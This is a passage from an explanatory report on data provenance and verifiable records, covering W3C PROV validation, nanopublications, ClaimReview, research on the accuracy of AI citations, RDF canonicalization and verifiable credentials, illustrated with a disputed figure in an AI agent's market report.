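Some records contradict themselves. Cheney, Missier and colleagues (2013), in *Constraints of the PROV Data Model*, set out rules for finding them. Several concern the order of events. For instance, an activity can't use an entity before the entity exists. Others concern types, so that nothing can be both an entity and an activity. These two statements together break one of the ordering rules:

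```
wasDerivedFrom(report-17, page-1)
wasDerivedFrom(page-1, report-17)
```

Under this rule, if one entity derives from another, the original must have come into existence strictly earlier. Writing g(x) for the moment when entity x came into existence, the statements require

g(page-1) < g(report-17) and g(report-17) < g(page-1),

which is impossible. Even so, an honest company could produce such a record. Suppose the trade association reads the market report in May and updates its page with material from it. If the company's software uses the name `page-1` for the page both before and after the update, it creates a circle. The remedy is to treat the two versions as two entities:

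```
wasDerivedFrom(report-17, page-1-march)
wasDerivedFrom(page-1-may, report-17)
```

This record is valid and useful to the overseer. If the May version also gives a figure of 12%, she should not count it as independent confirmation, because the association may have copied the figure from the report.

*An Online Validator for Provenance*, by Moreau, Huynh and Michaelides, describes a web service that carries out these checks. It first adds any missing events, such as the creation of `page-1`, which must have happened even if nobody recorded it. It then gives each ordered pair of events a 2 if the first must come strictly before the second, a 1 if it must come before or at the same time, and a 0 if no order is known. When event a comes before b with the number x, and b comes before c with the number y, the service gives a and c the larger of x and y, unless they already have a higher number.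 In the circular record, each page's creation comes before the other's with the number 2. The creation of `page-1` therefore gets a 2 relative to itself, and the record fails because an event cannot come strictly before itself.

The checks ignore clock times. A record can still be valid if it says that `page-1` was created in May and that the agent read it in March. Cheney and colleagues chose this because different systems' clocks may disagree, so a wrong time doesn't prove a wrong order. Software may flag suspicious dates separately. The checks also treat each bundle on its own, so they don't catch contradictions between the chart firm's log and the company's.

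Derivation in PROV is not transitive either. If the report derives from the association's page, and the page derives from a survey, it does not follow that the report derives from the survey, because the report may use only a sentence from the page that had nothing to do with the survey.

W3C recommends validating provenance records but does not require it, and a program may accept an invalid record. A valid record may still be false, because validation checks only whether the recorded history could have happened.

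### What PROV leaves out

PROV has no built-in way to sign records. Security was outside the working group's charter, although *The Rationale of PROV* calls the ability to hash and sign records essential for detecting tampering. A company can sign a PROV file like any other file, but the signature may no longer verify after the file is converted to another format. Software can write the same record as RDF, XML or PROV-N, and the standard does not require that a record converted from RDF to XML and back match the original. A signature that worked in every format would need one canonical form for all of them. PROV-CONSTRAINTS defines a normal form for testing whether two records are logically equivalent, but Cheney and colleagues accept that signing software has good reason to treat equivalent records as different.

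Moreau, Groth and colleagues also warn that if many tools came to rely on provenance, spammers might attack its users by publishing meaningless records that link to their own sites, or by passing off fake records as authentic. Honest records can also reveal confidential information if they are detailed. The chart firm's log could expose the structure of the heating company's sales table even if the log contains none of the figures.

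PROV also cannot show that a record is complete. A log that left out one of the agent's sources would still follow its rules. PROV makes most details optional because writers often don't have them. This makes records easier to write, but readers can't conclude anything from a missing statement. For example, the record above has no line about publishing. The user may have refused permission to publish, or may have given it without the software recording it.

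The company could fill this gap by adding an activity `publish` and the line `actedOnBehalfOf(report-agent, user, publish)`. That line would record the company's claim that the user consented, without providing evidence of it. Storing the user's original instruction and linking it to the activity as the agent's plan would be more informative. The overseer could then check whether the user had asked for a published report or only a draft. However, PROV does not specify what a plan contains, so she would have to read it herself or rely on software written for that company's format.

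PROV is also weak on citation. The company can treat a single sentence as an entity and record where it came from:

```
wasDerivedFrom(sentence-4, page-1, [prov:type='prov:Quotation'])
```

In PROV, `Quotation` means that someone copied all or part of the original, and `PrimarySource` refers to material by someone with direct experience of the subject. Moreau and Missier's example of the latter is Charles Joseph Minard's 1869 map of Napoleon's march on Moscow, for which he probably used the journal of a pharmacist in Napoleon's army. Neither term means that the source supports a claim derived from it, since a sentence can derive from a page that contradicts it.

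### Adoption in science and on the web

Dublin Core's page describes PROV as widely adopted, and names the workflow systems Apache Taverna and VisTrails and the online repository ProvStore. It also mentions dozens of programs, datasets and extensions in W3C's implementation report, but gives no figures for use. Before approving a Recommendation, W3C requires proof that people can implement it and that the implementations work together. The implementation report is good evidence of both, but much weaker evidence that anyone kept using the programs. Taverna's developers retired the project in 2020, and work on VisTrails had stopped some years before.

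Other workflow engines adopted PROV later. Scientists use the Common Workflow Language to describe workflows in a format that different engines can run. Its reference program writes a PROV record of each run if the user asks for one.

Several scientific communities found PROV too general and extended it. PROV can describe a workflow's run in detail, but it treats the workflow's design only as a plan with no set structure. ProvONE, from the earth-science data network DataONE, adds terms for the programs in a workflow, their inputs and outputs, and the channels between them. A scientist can then compare a run with the design and find a step that the workflow engine skipped. Ciccarese, Soiland-Reyes and colleagues (2013) published PAV, a vocabulary for scientific content that distinguishes, for example, a text's author from its curator. Astronomers built their own model. The *Provenance Data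 Model RFC Page* (2019) from IVOA, the alliance that sets data standards for observatories, describes how the model's developers compared their draft with W3C's model and with versions for other fields, including ProvONE.

Workflow Run RO-Crate, a newer format, describes runs much as PROV does but uses schema.org's terms. An RO-Crate is a folder of research files with a JSON-LD description of its contents, and the workflow version also records how a run produced them. It describes each run as a `CreateAction`, with an `object` that went in, a `result` that came out and an `agent` who started it. These correspond closely to PROV's activity, used, wasGeneratedBy and wasAssociatedWith, and the format's developers published a mapping. By 2024 six workflow systems could write the format, including Galaxy, which is popular with biologists.

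Public data portals have borrowed a few of the terms. Many governments describe their datasets with DCAT, another W3C vocabulary. In 2020, DCAT version 2 adopted wasGeneratedBy, which links a dataset to the activity that produced it, and a detailed form of attribution. The European profile for public portals includes both but makes them optional, so a portal can comply without giving any history of a dataset beyond its publisher and dates.

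The best figure for PROV's use in linked data generally is indirect. Moreau, Groth and colleagues report that about 35% of linked datasets exposed some provenance, in any vocabulary. They think Dublin Core, whose general terms include creator and date, was probably the most widely used vocabulary that covers provenance. The share using PROV's own terms must have been lower, perhaps much lower. A creator's name and a date would also not help an overseer reconstruct how the data was made.

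Wikidata, the open database connected to Wikipedia, is the main exception on the open web. Its RDF export uses PROV's wasDerivedFrom hundreds of millions of times to link statements to their references. Editors don't need to know PROV, because the software generates these links from the reference field they fill in. But an editor may add a reference to an existing statement because the source confirms it. The link is then inaccurate, since the source supports the statement but nobody derived the statement from it.

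### Automatic records and handwritten ones

*The Rationale of PROV* gives four reasons why provenance suits workflows. Scientists need a record in order to repeat an experiment. They built the workflow themselves, so they can understand the record. The workflow engine is a central program that developers can easily modify to capture what happens. The engine also often calls services on other computers, so a log on one machine is not enough, and developers have a reason to agree on a format.

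Recording provenance in the brain-scan workflow takes the scientist little effort. The engine passes the adjusted scans to the averaging program and receives the average brain. It already has the file names and times, so it can write the `used` and `wasGeneratedBy` statements automatically. Storing them is a small burden, and it falls on the scientist who will need them if a result looks wrong.

Few people used PROV on the open web. In W3C's *Paul Groth and Luc Moreau on Provenance* (2013), Groth put attribution first among PROV's uses, because people often copy and paste material and its creators often want credit. But a blogger who copies a paragraph uses a browser, a clipboard and a publishing program, none of which writes PROV. She would have to write the record by hand, for the benefit of the person she copied from. One of the PROV documents shows how a site can link a page to its provenance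 record, but the major browsers never displayed such records to readers. Search engines gave better listings to pages with schema.org markup but offered nothing comparable for PROV. Doctorow's point that people are too lazy to write metadata applies here more than his point that they lie in it, since too few people used PROV to make lying worthwhile.

AI agents are more like workflows than blogs in this respect. The software that runs the report agent passes each web page to the model and receives the text the model writes, so it can record both steps automatically. Researchers have already extended PROV for AI agents in a format named PROV-AGENT. Taufer, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data*, object that such formats trace what agents do within workflows but do not treat a person's request, the AI's response and the person's assessment of it as one unit.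 They collected about 800 exchanges between students and an AI assistant in a programming course, together with the state of the student's code each time. In 37 of 140 cases, a student completed or attempted an assignment without any recorded exchange. The researchers needed the code record to distinguish students who were managing alone from those who were stuck and never asked, because the AI log was empty for both.

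Derivation is harder to record for a model than for an ordinary program. The averaging program combines all the scans it receives, so each of them influences the result. A model may receive two web pages and draw on both, one or neither, and the surrounding software has access only to the model's inputs and outputs. The software can correctly record that the activity used both pages, but the overseer still has to read the saved copies to find out which page the 12% came from. If the figure appears in both, the record can't show which one the model drew on.

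## Signed claims and machine-readable citations, 2010 to 2026

A PROV record can show that the report agent read two web pages before it wrote the market report. But the customer is disputing a single sentence, and the overseer needs to know what supports it. Scientists and fact-checkers built formats for individual claims well before AI systems began to cite sources. Scientists publish single findings, with their provenance, as nanopublications. Fact-checkers use ClaimReview, a schema.org markup, to make their verdicts readable by search engines.

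### Nanopublications

In *The anatomy of a nanopublication* (2010), Groth, Gibson and Velterop proposed the nanopublication format because scientists were struggling to locate individual findings in a growing number of papers. Many papers also repeated the same findings, which made it hard to tell where a finding came from.

A nanopublication holds one assertion, such as a link between a gene and a disease. It uses the named graphs that Carroll and colleagues had proposed five years earlier. One graph contains the assertion, another its provenance, and another the publication details, meaning who made the nanopublication itself and from what. A short head graph ties these together. Kuhn, Meroño-Peñuela and colleagues (2018), in *Nanopublications*, give an example from a database of bird diets. In simplified form it looks like this:

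```
assertion {
  hairy-woodpecker  eats   bark-beetle .
  meal              place  conifer-woodland .
  meal              date   1962-12-01 }

provenance {
  assertion  wasDerivedFrom  study-published-1985 }

publication-details {
  this-nanopublication  createdBy    conversion-software .
  this-nanopublication  derivedFrom  bird-diet-database }
```

The woodpecker ate the beetle in 1962, a paper reported it in 1985, and software converted the database entry into a nanopublication more than thirty years later. Any of these steps could have introduced a mistake. A biologist who doubts that the bird eats this beetle would read the 1985 paper. If she suspects a conversion error, she would compare the nanopublication with the database entry.

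### Trusty URIs

Carroll and colleagues wanted a graph's name to permanently identify one set of statements, but anyone who controls a web address can change its content. Kuhn and Dumontier (2014) solved this in *Trusty URIs* by putting a hash of the content in the address. (A URI is a name in the form of a web address.) The woodpecker nanopublication's address ends in a code that starts with `RAzquSkw`. `RA` identifies the method, and the next 43 characters are the hash.

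The difficulty is that a nanopublication contains its own address, since the publication details have to refer to it. The software therefore has to hash a text that already includes the hash. It gets around this as follows:

1. It writes the address with a blank space where the code will go.
2. It canonicalizes the graph by sorting the statements.
3. It computes the SHA-256 digest, adds two zero bits to make 258, and writes the result as 43 characters of six bits each.
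4. It puts the code into every blank space.

A checking program reverses the last step, computes the hash again and compares the two hashes. If one nanopublication cites another by its Trusty URI, its own hash also fixes the content of the one it cites, and of everything that one cites in the same way. If the trade association had published its 12% figure this way, the market report could have cited that exact statement. The overseer could then have fetched a copy from any server, even one she didn't trust.

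A nanopublication still needs a signature to show who made it. Kuhn and Dumontier also point out that a publisher can change the content, compute a new address and claim that nothing has changed. This deception fails only if someone else has already linked to the old address.

### Who publishes nanopublications

By 2018, Kuhn and colleagues had counted 10,803,231 nanopublications, mostly from the life sciences. These covered diseases and genes, proteins, drugs, biological pathways, and species that eat or infect one another. The average nanopublication contained 35 RDF statements, fewer than six of which made up the assertion.

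Software had produced most of the nanopublications from existing databases. The latest version of DisGeNET, a database of links between genes and diseases, supplied 1,469,541 of them, and a growing part of its data came from a program that extracts such links from the abstracts of papers. Some of these nanopublications may therefore cite a paper whose abstract the program misread.

Few of these early nanopublications had signatures. A newer network accepts only signed ones. Nanopub Registry's *How many nanopublications have been published?* (2026), itself a signed nanopublication, counts roughly 80,000 nanopublications in the new network and around 11 million in the old archive. *A Robust Decentralized Infrastructure for Trust-Aware Open Knowledge Sharing* (2026) reports that 616 people and programs had signed the new ones by May 2026. A single bot had signed about 41% of them, and the ten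 busiest signers about 87%.

The new network has a defence against the kind of flooding that ruined PGP's key servers. Each server's operator names a few trusted accounts, which share a total score of 1. An account keeps a tenth of its score and divides the rest among the accounts it endorses. The score determines how much an account may publish. An attacker's fake accounts can divide a score among themselves but can never increase it. However, every account above a very low threshold gets a minimum allowance, so a careless endorsement could still let in many small publishers. The designers have not yet tested the system against real attackers.

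### ClaimReview

ClaimReview began in 2015, when Glenn Kessler, the *Washington Post*'s fact-checker, asked Google to highlight fact-checks in its search results. Lim (2019), in *A better ClaimReview to grow a global fact-check database*, describes how staff from Google, schema.org and Duke University's Reporters' Lab then designed the markup. A fact-checker adds a few lines of code to an article, giving the claim, who made it and the verdict. For the disputed figure, the code might be:

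```
{ "@type": "ClaimReview",
  "claimReviewed": "Heat-pump sales rose 12% last year",
  "itemReviewed": { "@type": "Claim", "author": "trade-association" },
  "reviewRating": { "alternateName": "False" } }
```

The evidence for the verdict stays in the article, where people can read it but most software can't use it. In 2016 Google News began labelling fact-checks, which Google said it identified partly by looking for this markup. Google Search followed in April 2017, showing the claim and the verdict beneath the link. Farber (2017) noted that any organisation could take part by adding the code, whereas Facebook worked with a preselected group.

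Fact-checkers had a reason to add the markup, because Google's results reached far more people than their own sites did. In 2019 Google reported that marked-up fact-checks appeared more than 11 million times a day. A journalist at Africa Check told Lim that the markup had increased the site's traffic and helped it compete with larger publishers. Even so, only half of the roughly 160 organisations that the Reporters' Lab tracked were using the markup. The American journalism institute Poynter (2021) reported that by February 2021 fact-checkers in 56 countries had used it more than 100,000 times.

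Google also paid for much of this growth. *Reporters' Lab to launch project to promote ClaimReview* (Ryan, 2018) announced a $200,000 grant from the company to recruit more publishers. Google also decided which pages to highlight, and in July 2021 it stopped highlighting those with more than one ClaimReview, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Fact Check Guidelines Now Disallows Multiple ClaimReview Per Page* (2021). A fact-checker who covered ten claims from a debate in one article then had to split the article or lose the highlighting.

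On 12 June 2025, Google (2025) announced that it would stop showing ClaimReview and six other kinds of markup in search results. It said that sites did not commonly use them and that the displays no longer added significant value. Fact-checkers had tagged more than 250,000 articles by then, and Google had not consulted them. The year before, Google had told the European Commission that people in the EU had seen fact-check results 120 million times in six months. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity that had received Google money to develop its tools, complained in *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) that search results now left out the verdict, which could mislead people who read only the result.

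A Google spokesperson told the International Fact-Checking Network that the company's tests had found no effect on traffic to the pages. This is hard to reconcile with Africa Check's experience, but the two accounts are six years apart, and only Google has the data to resolve the difference. Poynter (2025), which runs the network, also reported that some fact-checkers were already using ClaimReview to supply chatbots with verdicts.

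Bing and Facebook had also read the markup, but Google gave most publishers their reason to write it. P3P had depended on Internet Explorer in a similar way. Because ClaimReview is an open format, Google's decision left the 250,000 existing records intact and usable, but it removed the reward for adding new ones. Fact-checkers were also short of money for other reasons. Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026) counted more than 30 projects that stopped posting in 2025 and 10 that started.

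### Retrieval, derivation and support

Many AI systems now search the web before they answer and attach links to their sentences. Readers usually take a link to mean that the page supports the sentence. The system's own records may contain only the fact that it fetched the page. An overseer has to keep three relations apart:

| Relation | In the heat-pump case | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
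| Retrieval | The agent fetched the association's page | The agent's software logs it |
| Derivation | The 12% in the report came from that page | Change the page, run the agent again and see whether the figure changes |
| Support | The page gives good grounds for the sentence in the report | Read both and compare their meaning |

A sound provenance record can accompany a false citation. Suppose the association's page reads, "Sales in Germany rose 12% last year, while sales in Europe as a whole fell 4%." The agent misreads it, writes "Sales rose 12% last year" in its report on Europe, and links to the page. The company's log contains two PROV statements:

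```
used(write, page-1)
wasDerivedFrom(sentence-4, page-1)
```

The record obeys PROV's validity rules, the page's digest matches the archived copy, and the company's signature verifies, but the page contradicts the sentence that cites it.

The opposite mismatch is also common. A model may write a figure that it learned in training and then cite a page that happens to contain it, so the page supports the sentence but was not its source. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Wallat and colleagues in which up to 57% of citations lacked this kind of faithfulness. This may not matter to the customer who only wants to know whether the figure is right, but it does matter if the association later corrects its page, because a system that answers from memory could go on repeating the old figure while linking to the corrected page.

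Ozturk and Aydiner tested five cases by changing a source and running the system again, and each time the answer followed the altered text. Five cases are too few to establish much, and the researchers treat the result as a partial observation because they did not complete the rest of the test. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of agent records, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest marking a link as a "candidate" when a log shows only that content could have flowed from a source to a claim.

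### How accurate AI citations are

Early chatbots wrote references from memory and invented many of them. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for references on 42 topics. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist. The invented references named real journals and included a hyperlink more often than the genuine ones did (18% against 5%), so a link did not indicate quality.

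Web search has reduced the problem but not ended it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), which recounts these earlier results, found that between 3% and 13% of the web addresses cited by commercial systems were fabricated. Deep research agents are AI agents that run many searches and write a long report with citations.

A citation can link to a real, relevant page that doesn't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models as deep research agents and scored each citation on whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether the page supported the claim (factual accuracy). The links mostly worked and led to relevant pages. Factual accuracy was the weakest score for every company's models, and it fell further when the agents searched more. An overseer who clicks a few links and sees relevant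 pages could easily overestimate how well the citations support the claims. Newer models may do better than the ones tested.

Invented references have also got past editors and reviewers into published research. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined every paper from three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 of about 17,800 papers cited at least one work that does not exist. The share rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025.

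*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined references in computing education research. Software flagged 464 as suspicious, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 30 of them, in 14 papers, were fabricated. At the field's largest conference, the number of fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

Two much larger studies disagree about the scale. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares them:

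- Topaz and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet*, checked about 125.6 million references in roughly 2.5 million papers and found 4,046 fabricated ones. One paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, and one in 277 in early 2026.
- Zhao and colleagues studied 111 million references in a similar number of papers, from four collections, and estimated that about 146,932 fabricated ones appeared in 2025 alone.

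The first figure is a count of references that the researchers identified, and the second is an estimated total for a different body of literature, so the difference between them does not show that either is wrong. Both studies found a steep rise.

Detection software also makes mistakes. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) repeated an earlier audit of 50 survey papers about AI, this time reading the references from the papers' source files. It found that four papers contained a total of 13 fabricated references, including one credited to an author called "The AI Guy". The earlier audit had failed to extract any citations from 16 of the 50 papers, including three of the four with fabricated references.

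### Evidence records for AI answers

Several research groups have proposed that AI systems attach a structured record to each answer containing the evidence for every important claim. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that PROV is insufficient for deep research agents because it can record an agent's actions but has no relation for "this passage supports this claim" or "these two sources conflict". It proposes an encoding that adds such relations. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (2026) describes a program that checks records of search answers. The paper's tests confirmed that the program follows its own rules, but independent reviewers have not yet judged whether its verdicts are right.

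Ozturk and Aydiner give the most detailed account of an attempt to build such a system. Their Knowledge Layer Model is an open specification for the record that should accompany an AI answer. The record links each claim to its evidence and includes the system's assessment of that evidence. If a value is missing, the record must give the reason instead of a zero, so that nobody mistakes a missing measurement for a measured zero. Both work for the organisation that develops the system they tested, which makes their long list of failures more credible than a list of successes would be.

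One program failed because it scored support by counting the words that a claim and its source share. In a set of constructed examples, it gave claims that the source contradicted a higher average score (0.89) than claims that the source supported (0.78). In the heat-pump example, "Sales rose 21% last year" shares almost every word with "Sales rose 12% last year", although the two contradict each other.

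The researchers also compared 64 contradicted claims with 12 that the source did not address. They wanted the unaddressed claim to score higher in at least 65% of the 768 possible pairs. It did so in about 6 pairs, or 0.8%.

They then wrote a detector that looks for conflicting numbers, dates, names and negations. It did well on constructed examples that they had kept aside for testing, but much worse on answers that a live system had produced:

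| Test set | Bad claims or answers caught | Good ones wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed examples | 52 of 59 contradicted claims | 3 of 26 supported claims |
| Live answers, flagging contradictions only | 19 of 59 invented answers | 34 of 137 clean answers |
| Live answers, also flagging silent sources | 33 of 59 invented answers | 46 of 137 clean answers |

An overseer who relied on the last version would miss almost half of the invented answers and waste time on a third of the good ones.

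Another fault occurred when the software trimmed retrieved text to fit the model's input. The system's search step found text containing the right answer in 221 test cases, but the trimming removed that text in 118 of them. A log of retrieved sources would have listed the right document in all 221 cases, including the 118 in which the model never received the relevant passage. After a repair, the passage reached the model in every case. To be useful, a log therefore has to store exactly what the model received.

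The team also tried to tie answers to sources more directly. In this version, the system selected one unit of knowledge and applied only that unit's adjustments to the model. It answered none of 15 test questions correctly.

They also ran their verification program on a record from the live service. The program confirmed that the record's signature was genuine, but the record did not meet its own specification. It failed the checks on content integrity, missing values and its list of components, and the program could not carry out the remaining two checks.

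### Identifiers, retraction notices and stored copies

Invented references are the easiest of these problems to catch automatically. Most journal articles have a DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers register with the article's title and authors. Crossref, the largest registry for scholarly work, held about 170 million records in 2025, according to *The Importance of the Digital Object Identifier (DOI)* (2025). A program can look up each reference and flag those with no match.

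A citation checker has to confirm that the DOI exists and that its record matches the cited title and authors. In one study of medical references from chatbots, only 16% to 20% of the references to real papers had the correct DOI. A missing record doesn't prove that a reference is fabricated, because many books, reports and web pages have no DOI. Neither page that the report agent read would have one.

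A DOI does not fix a work's text, because a publisher can correct an article under the same DOI. Any change to a nanopublication, however, gives it a new Trusty URI. For an ordinary web page, saving a copy and a hash at the moment of reading gives much the same protection. Hashes added later give less protection. Ozturk and Aydiner hashed 7,230 already stored pieces of text and found no mismatches when they recomputed the hashes, but this check could not detect changes made before the hashing. They propose a strict test for old answers, in which a source counts as restored only if both its version and its hash match the record, so a newer page at the same address would fail. They have not yet run this test.

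Stored copies preserve what a source contained, including anything its publisher later withdrew, so the overseer also needs to know about retractions. In the nanopublication network, a retraction is itself a nanopublication that includes the Trusty URI of the one it withdraws. The servers mark the original as invalid but keep it, so readers can still read it.

The main source for retractions of journal articles is the Retraction Watch database, which Crossref acquired in 2023 and made public. A program can check an AI answer's references against the database by DOI when the system writes the answer and again months later. The second check matters because a paper may be retracted after the agent reads it. News sites and trade associations have no comparable system, and many simply edit the page.

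A retraction notice applies to a whole paper, so readers cannot tell from it whether a particular claim is wrong. The authors may have withdrawn the paper over one faulty experiment, while the AI answer cites another. Readers also cannot tell from the notice whether the retracted paper affected the answer, because the system may have listed it but taken the claim from elsewhere. With a claim-level record, software could at least find every sentence that cites the paper and send each one for review.

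The reviewer must decide what the sentence means. In the heat-pump report, she has to notice that "Sales rose 12% last year" refers to Europe, because the report is about Europe, while the page's 12% figure is for Germany. Software such as ReportBench, a 2025 benchmark, already uses AI agents to compare cited statements with their sources. But *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found no benchmark that checks the whole chain from claim to citation to passage and also assesses whether the source is reliable.

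When people or programs do judge support, the result depends on which claims they count. Ozturk and Aydiner define the claim support rate as

claim support rate = fully supported claims / all important claims.

Suppose the market report makes 20 important claims, reviewers can open the evidence for 15, and that evidence fully supports 12. The rate is 12/20, or 60%. If the company divided by the 15 checkable claims instead, it could advertise 80% and raise the figure further by making its weakest sources inaccessible.

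## Signed linked data, verifiable credentials and decentralized identifiers, 2012 to 2026

An overseer judging whether a source supports a claim first needs to know that nobody has altered the record connecting them. This is fairly easy to check for nanopublications, because their software names everything in a record, sorts the statements and hashes the result. Most linked data includes things without names, and W3C had no standard way to hash it until 2024. By then W3C had also standardized verifiable credentials, which are signed claims such as diplomas and licences, and decentralized identifiers (DIDs) for the people and organisations that sign them. Many of the same developers worked on all three standards. But the EU's digital identity wallet, the most ambitious project to use signed credentials, requires simpler formats.

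### Canonicalizing an RDF graph

The statements in an RDF graph have no fixed order, so two programs can write out the same graph differently and get different hashes. Sorting the statements before hashing solves this if everything in the graph has a name that all programs share.

Linked data often describes things without naming them. A programmer who writes `"author": { "employer": "heating-company" }` in JSON-LD states that an unnamed author works for the company. In RDF, such an unnamed thing is a blank node. A program that lists the statements has to give the author a label, and different programs may choose different labels, such as `e0` and `x7`. Hogan's *Canonical Forms for Isomorphic and Equivalent RDF* attributes the lack of practical methods for several basic operations on graphs to blank nodes.

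Sporny and Longley (2011), in *RDF Graph Normalization*, drafted a way to give blank nodes the same labels everywhere. Developers used versions from 2012 and 2015, and in May 2024 W3C made a slightly revised version a standard under the name RDFC-1.0. Longley (2024), in *RDF Dataset Canonicalization*, demonstrates it on a graph with two blank nodes, here with shortened names:

```
p    q   e0
p    r   e1
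e0   s   u
e1   t   u
```

One could read this as a report, `p`, with an unnamed author and an unnamed reviewer. The author works for company `u`, and the reviewer advises it. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It collects the statements that mention each blank node. For `e0` these are the first and the third.
2. In each node's statements, it writes `a` for the node itself and `z` for any other blank node. It then sorts and hashes them. The hash for `e0` begins 21d1dd5b, and the hash for `e1` begins 6fa0b9bd.
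3. It gives new labels to the nodes in the order of their hashes, so `e0` becomes `c14n0` and `e1` becomes `c14n1`.
4. It writes out all the statements with the new labels and sorts them.

```
p       q   c14n0
p       r   c14n1
c14n0   s   u
c14n1   t   u
```

The original labels do not affect the hashes, so a program that started with `x7` and `x2` would produce the same text. The program can then hash and sign this text. The signature on a PROV record could therefore remain valid after conversion from one RDF format to another, though not after conversion to PROV's XML version. The algorithm does not standardize how values are written. RDF treats the numbers "01" and "1" as distinct, so a program that changes one to the other breaks the signature.

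### The costly worst case

Sometimes several blank nodes have the same hash after step 2. The algorithm then starts from each of them in turn, follows the statements to other blank nodes and numbers these in the order it reaches them. It turns each route into text, hashes it and uses the hashes to rank the nodes. In one of Longley's examples, each of two blank nodes has the other as both its "next" and its "previous". The two routes give the same hash because the nodes are interchangeable, so either can become `c14n0` without changing the final text.

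If a node has several neighbours that look alike, the algorithm tries every order of visiting them. There are k! orders for k neighbours, or 6 for three and 3,628,800 for ten, and each visit may start another search of the same kind. Comparing such nodes is a form of the graph isomorphism problem, which Longley describes as probably hard to solve quickly in the worst case. Real data rarely has this structure, but an attacker can construct a "poison" graph to tie up a server that checks signatures from strangers, much as the flooded PGP keys tied up GnuPG.

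The standard requires programs to stop early on such graphs and lets their developers choose the limit. Longley and Sporny work at Digital Bazaar, whose JavaScript version, *rdf-canonize*, by default limits deep searches in proportion to the number of nodes that share a hash. RDF.ex's *RDF.Canonicalization*, written for Elixir, limits the total number of searches to 50 times the number of blank nodes. A legitimate but unusual graph might therefore verify in one program and cause an error in another. Developers of AI agents' logs can avoid this problem by naming every node.

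### Issuers, holders and verifiers

The plan for the Semantic Web included an installer, Anna, who sends a wholesaler signed statements to show that she may buy refrigerant. W3C's standard for such statements appeared in 2019. In May 2025 W3C published version 2.0 and six related standards, as Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard* reported. Alkhraishi, Andrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1*, describe three roles. An issuer (the regulator that certifies installers) makes the credential, a holder (Anna) keeps it, usually in a wallet app, and a verifier (the wholesaler) checks it. In simplified form, the credential might be:

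```
{ "@context": ["credentials-v2", "installer-terms"],
  "type": ["VerifiableCredential", "InstallerCertificate"],
  "issuer": "did:web:regulator.example",
  "validFrom": "2026-01-15T00:00:00Z",
  "credentialSubject": {
    "name": "Anna Berg",
    "birthDate": "1991-04-02",
    "address": "12 Mill Lane",
    "certifiedFor": "refrigerants" },
  "credentialStatus": { "list": "status-list-7", "index": "94567" } }
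```

Anna sends it inside a presentation, a short-lived message that can contain credentials from several issuers. The wholesaler's program checks the signature, the dates and the status. It must also decide whether to accept the issuer, since anyone can issue an installer's certificate. W3C is drafting a format that a ministry, for example, could use to publish a signed list of the bodies that may certify installers, similar to the trust lists for web certificates.

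A thief who copied Anna's credential could present it. To prevent this, the regulator can include Anna's public key in the credential. When Anna presents the credential, the wholesaler's program sends a random value, and her wallet signs it with the matching private key.

The last line of the credential is for revocation. The regulator publishes one list of bits, with 1 for each revoked credential and 0 for the rest, and the wholesaler's program downloads the whole list and reads bit 94,567. This way the regulator doesn't find out that the wholesaler looked up Anna's credential, as it would if it ran a web page for each one. A list for 131,072 credentials takes up 16 kilobytes, or a few hundred bytes when compressed if only a handful are revoked. An overseer who looks into a sale two years later needs the list from the day of the sale, because the current one may include a later revocation.

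### Data Integrity proofs and signed JSON

W3C standardized two ways to sign a credential. Longley and Sporny (2024), in *Verifiable Credential Data Integrity 1.0*, define a proof that goes inside the credential as an extra key. The issuer's software canonicalizes the credential, usually with RDFC-1.0, and hashes it. It does the same with the details of the proof, such as its date, its purpose and the key to use, and signs the two hashes together:

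signature = sign(hash of proof details + hash of credential),

where + means writing one after the other. Nobody can then change the date of the proof without breaking the signature. A credential can contain several proofs, and they can form a chain that a checker has to follow in order.

The alternative wraps the credential in a signed envelope. JOSE, a family of standards that web developers already used to sign login tokens, turns the JSON into a string of characters, puts a short header in front, and signs both. COSE does the same in a binary format that can make a credential compact enough to fit in a QR code. Neither needs canonicalization, because the signature covers the exact bytes the issuer sent.

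| | Data Integrity with RDFC-1.0 | JOSE or COSE |
|---|---|---|
| The signature covers | The graph | The exact bytes |
| Someone reorders the keys | It still verifies | It fails |
| Someone converts the credential to another RDF format | It still verifies | It fails, so the verifier needs the original |
| Software the checker needs | A JSON-LD reader, RDFC-1.0 and a signature library | A signature library |

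Some Data Integrity methods avoid RDFC-1.0 by converting the JSON text to a fixed form, mainly by sorting its keys. Alkhraishi and colleagues list 18 Data Integrity methods, 11 of which use signature schemes that should resist quantum computers. According to the minutes of a W3C community meeting, *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026), Sporny said Google had brought forward its deadline for switching to such schemes from 2034 to 2029. W3C is also drafting a way for issuers to publish fingerprints of the credentials they have issued. If someone later broke the regulator's old key and forged a certificate, the forgery's fingerprint would be missing from the list.

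### When the context changes the meaning

A Data Integrity proof made with RDFC-1.0 covers the graph, but most programs read the JSON. The context connects the two by mapping short keys to full identifiers. Someone who can replace the context may be able to change what a program reads without changing the graph. Suppose a signed record has separate keys for a report's drafter and approver. With a doctored context, a program looking for the approver might find the drafter's name, and the signature check would still pass.

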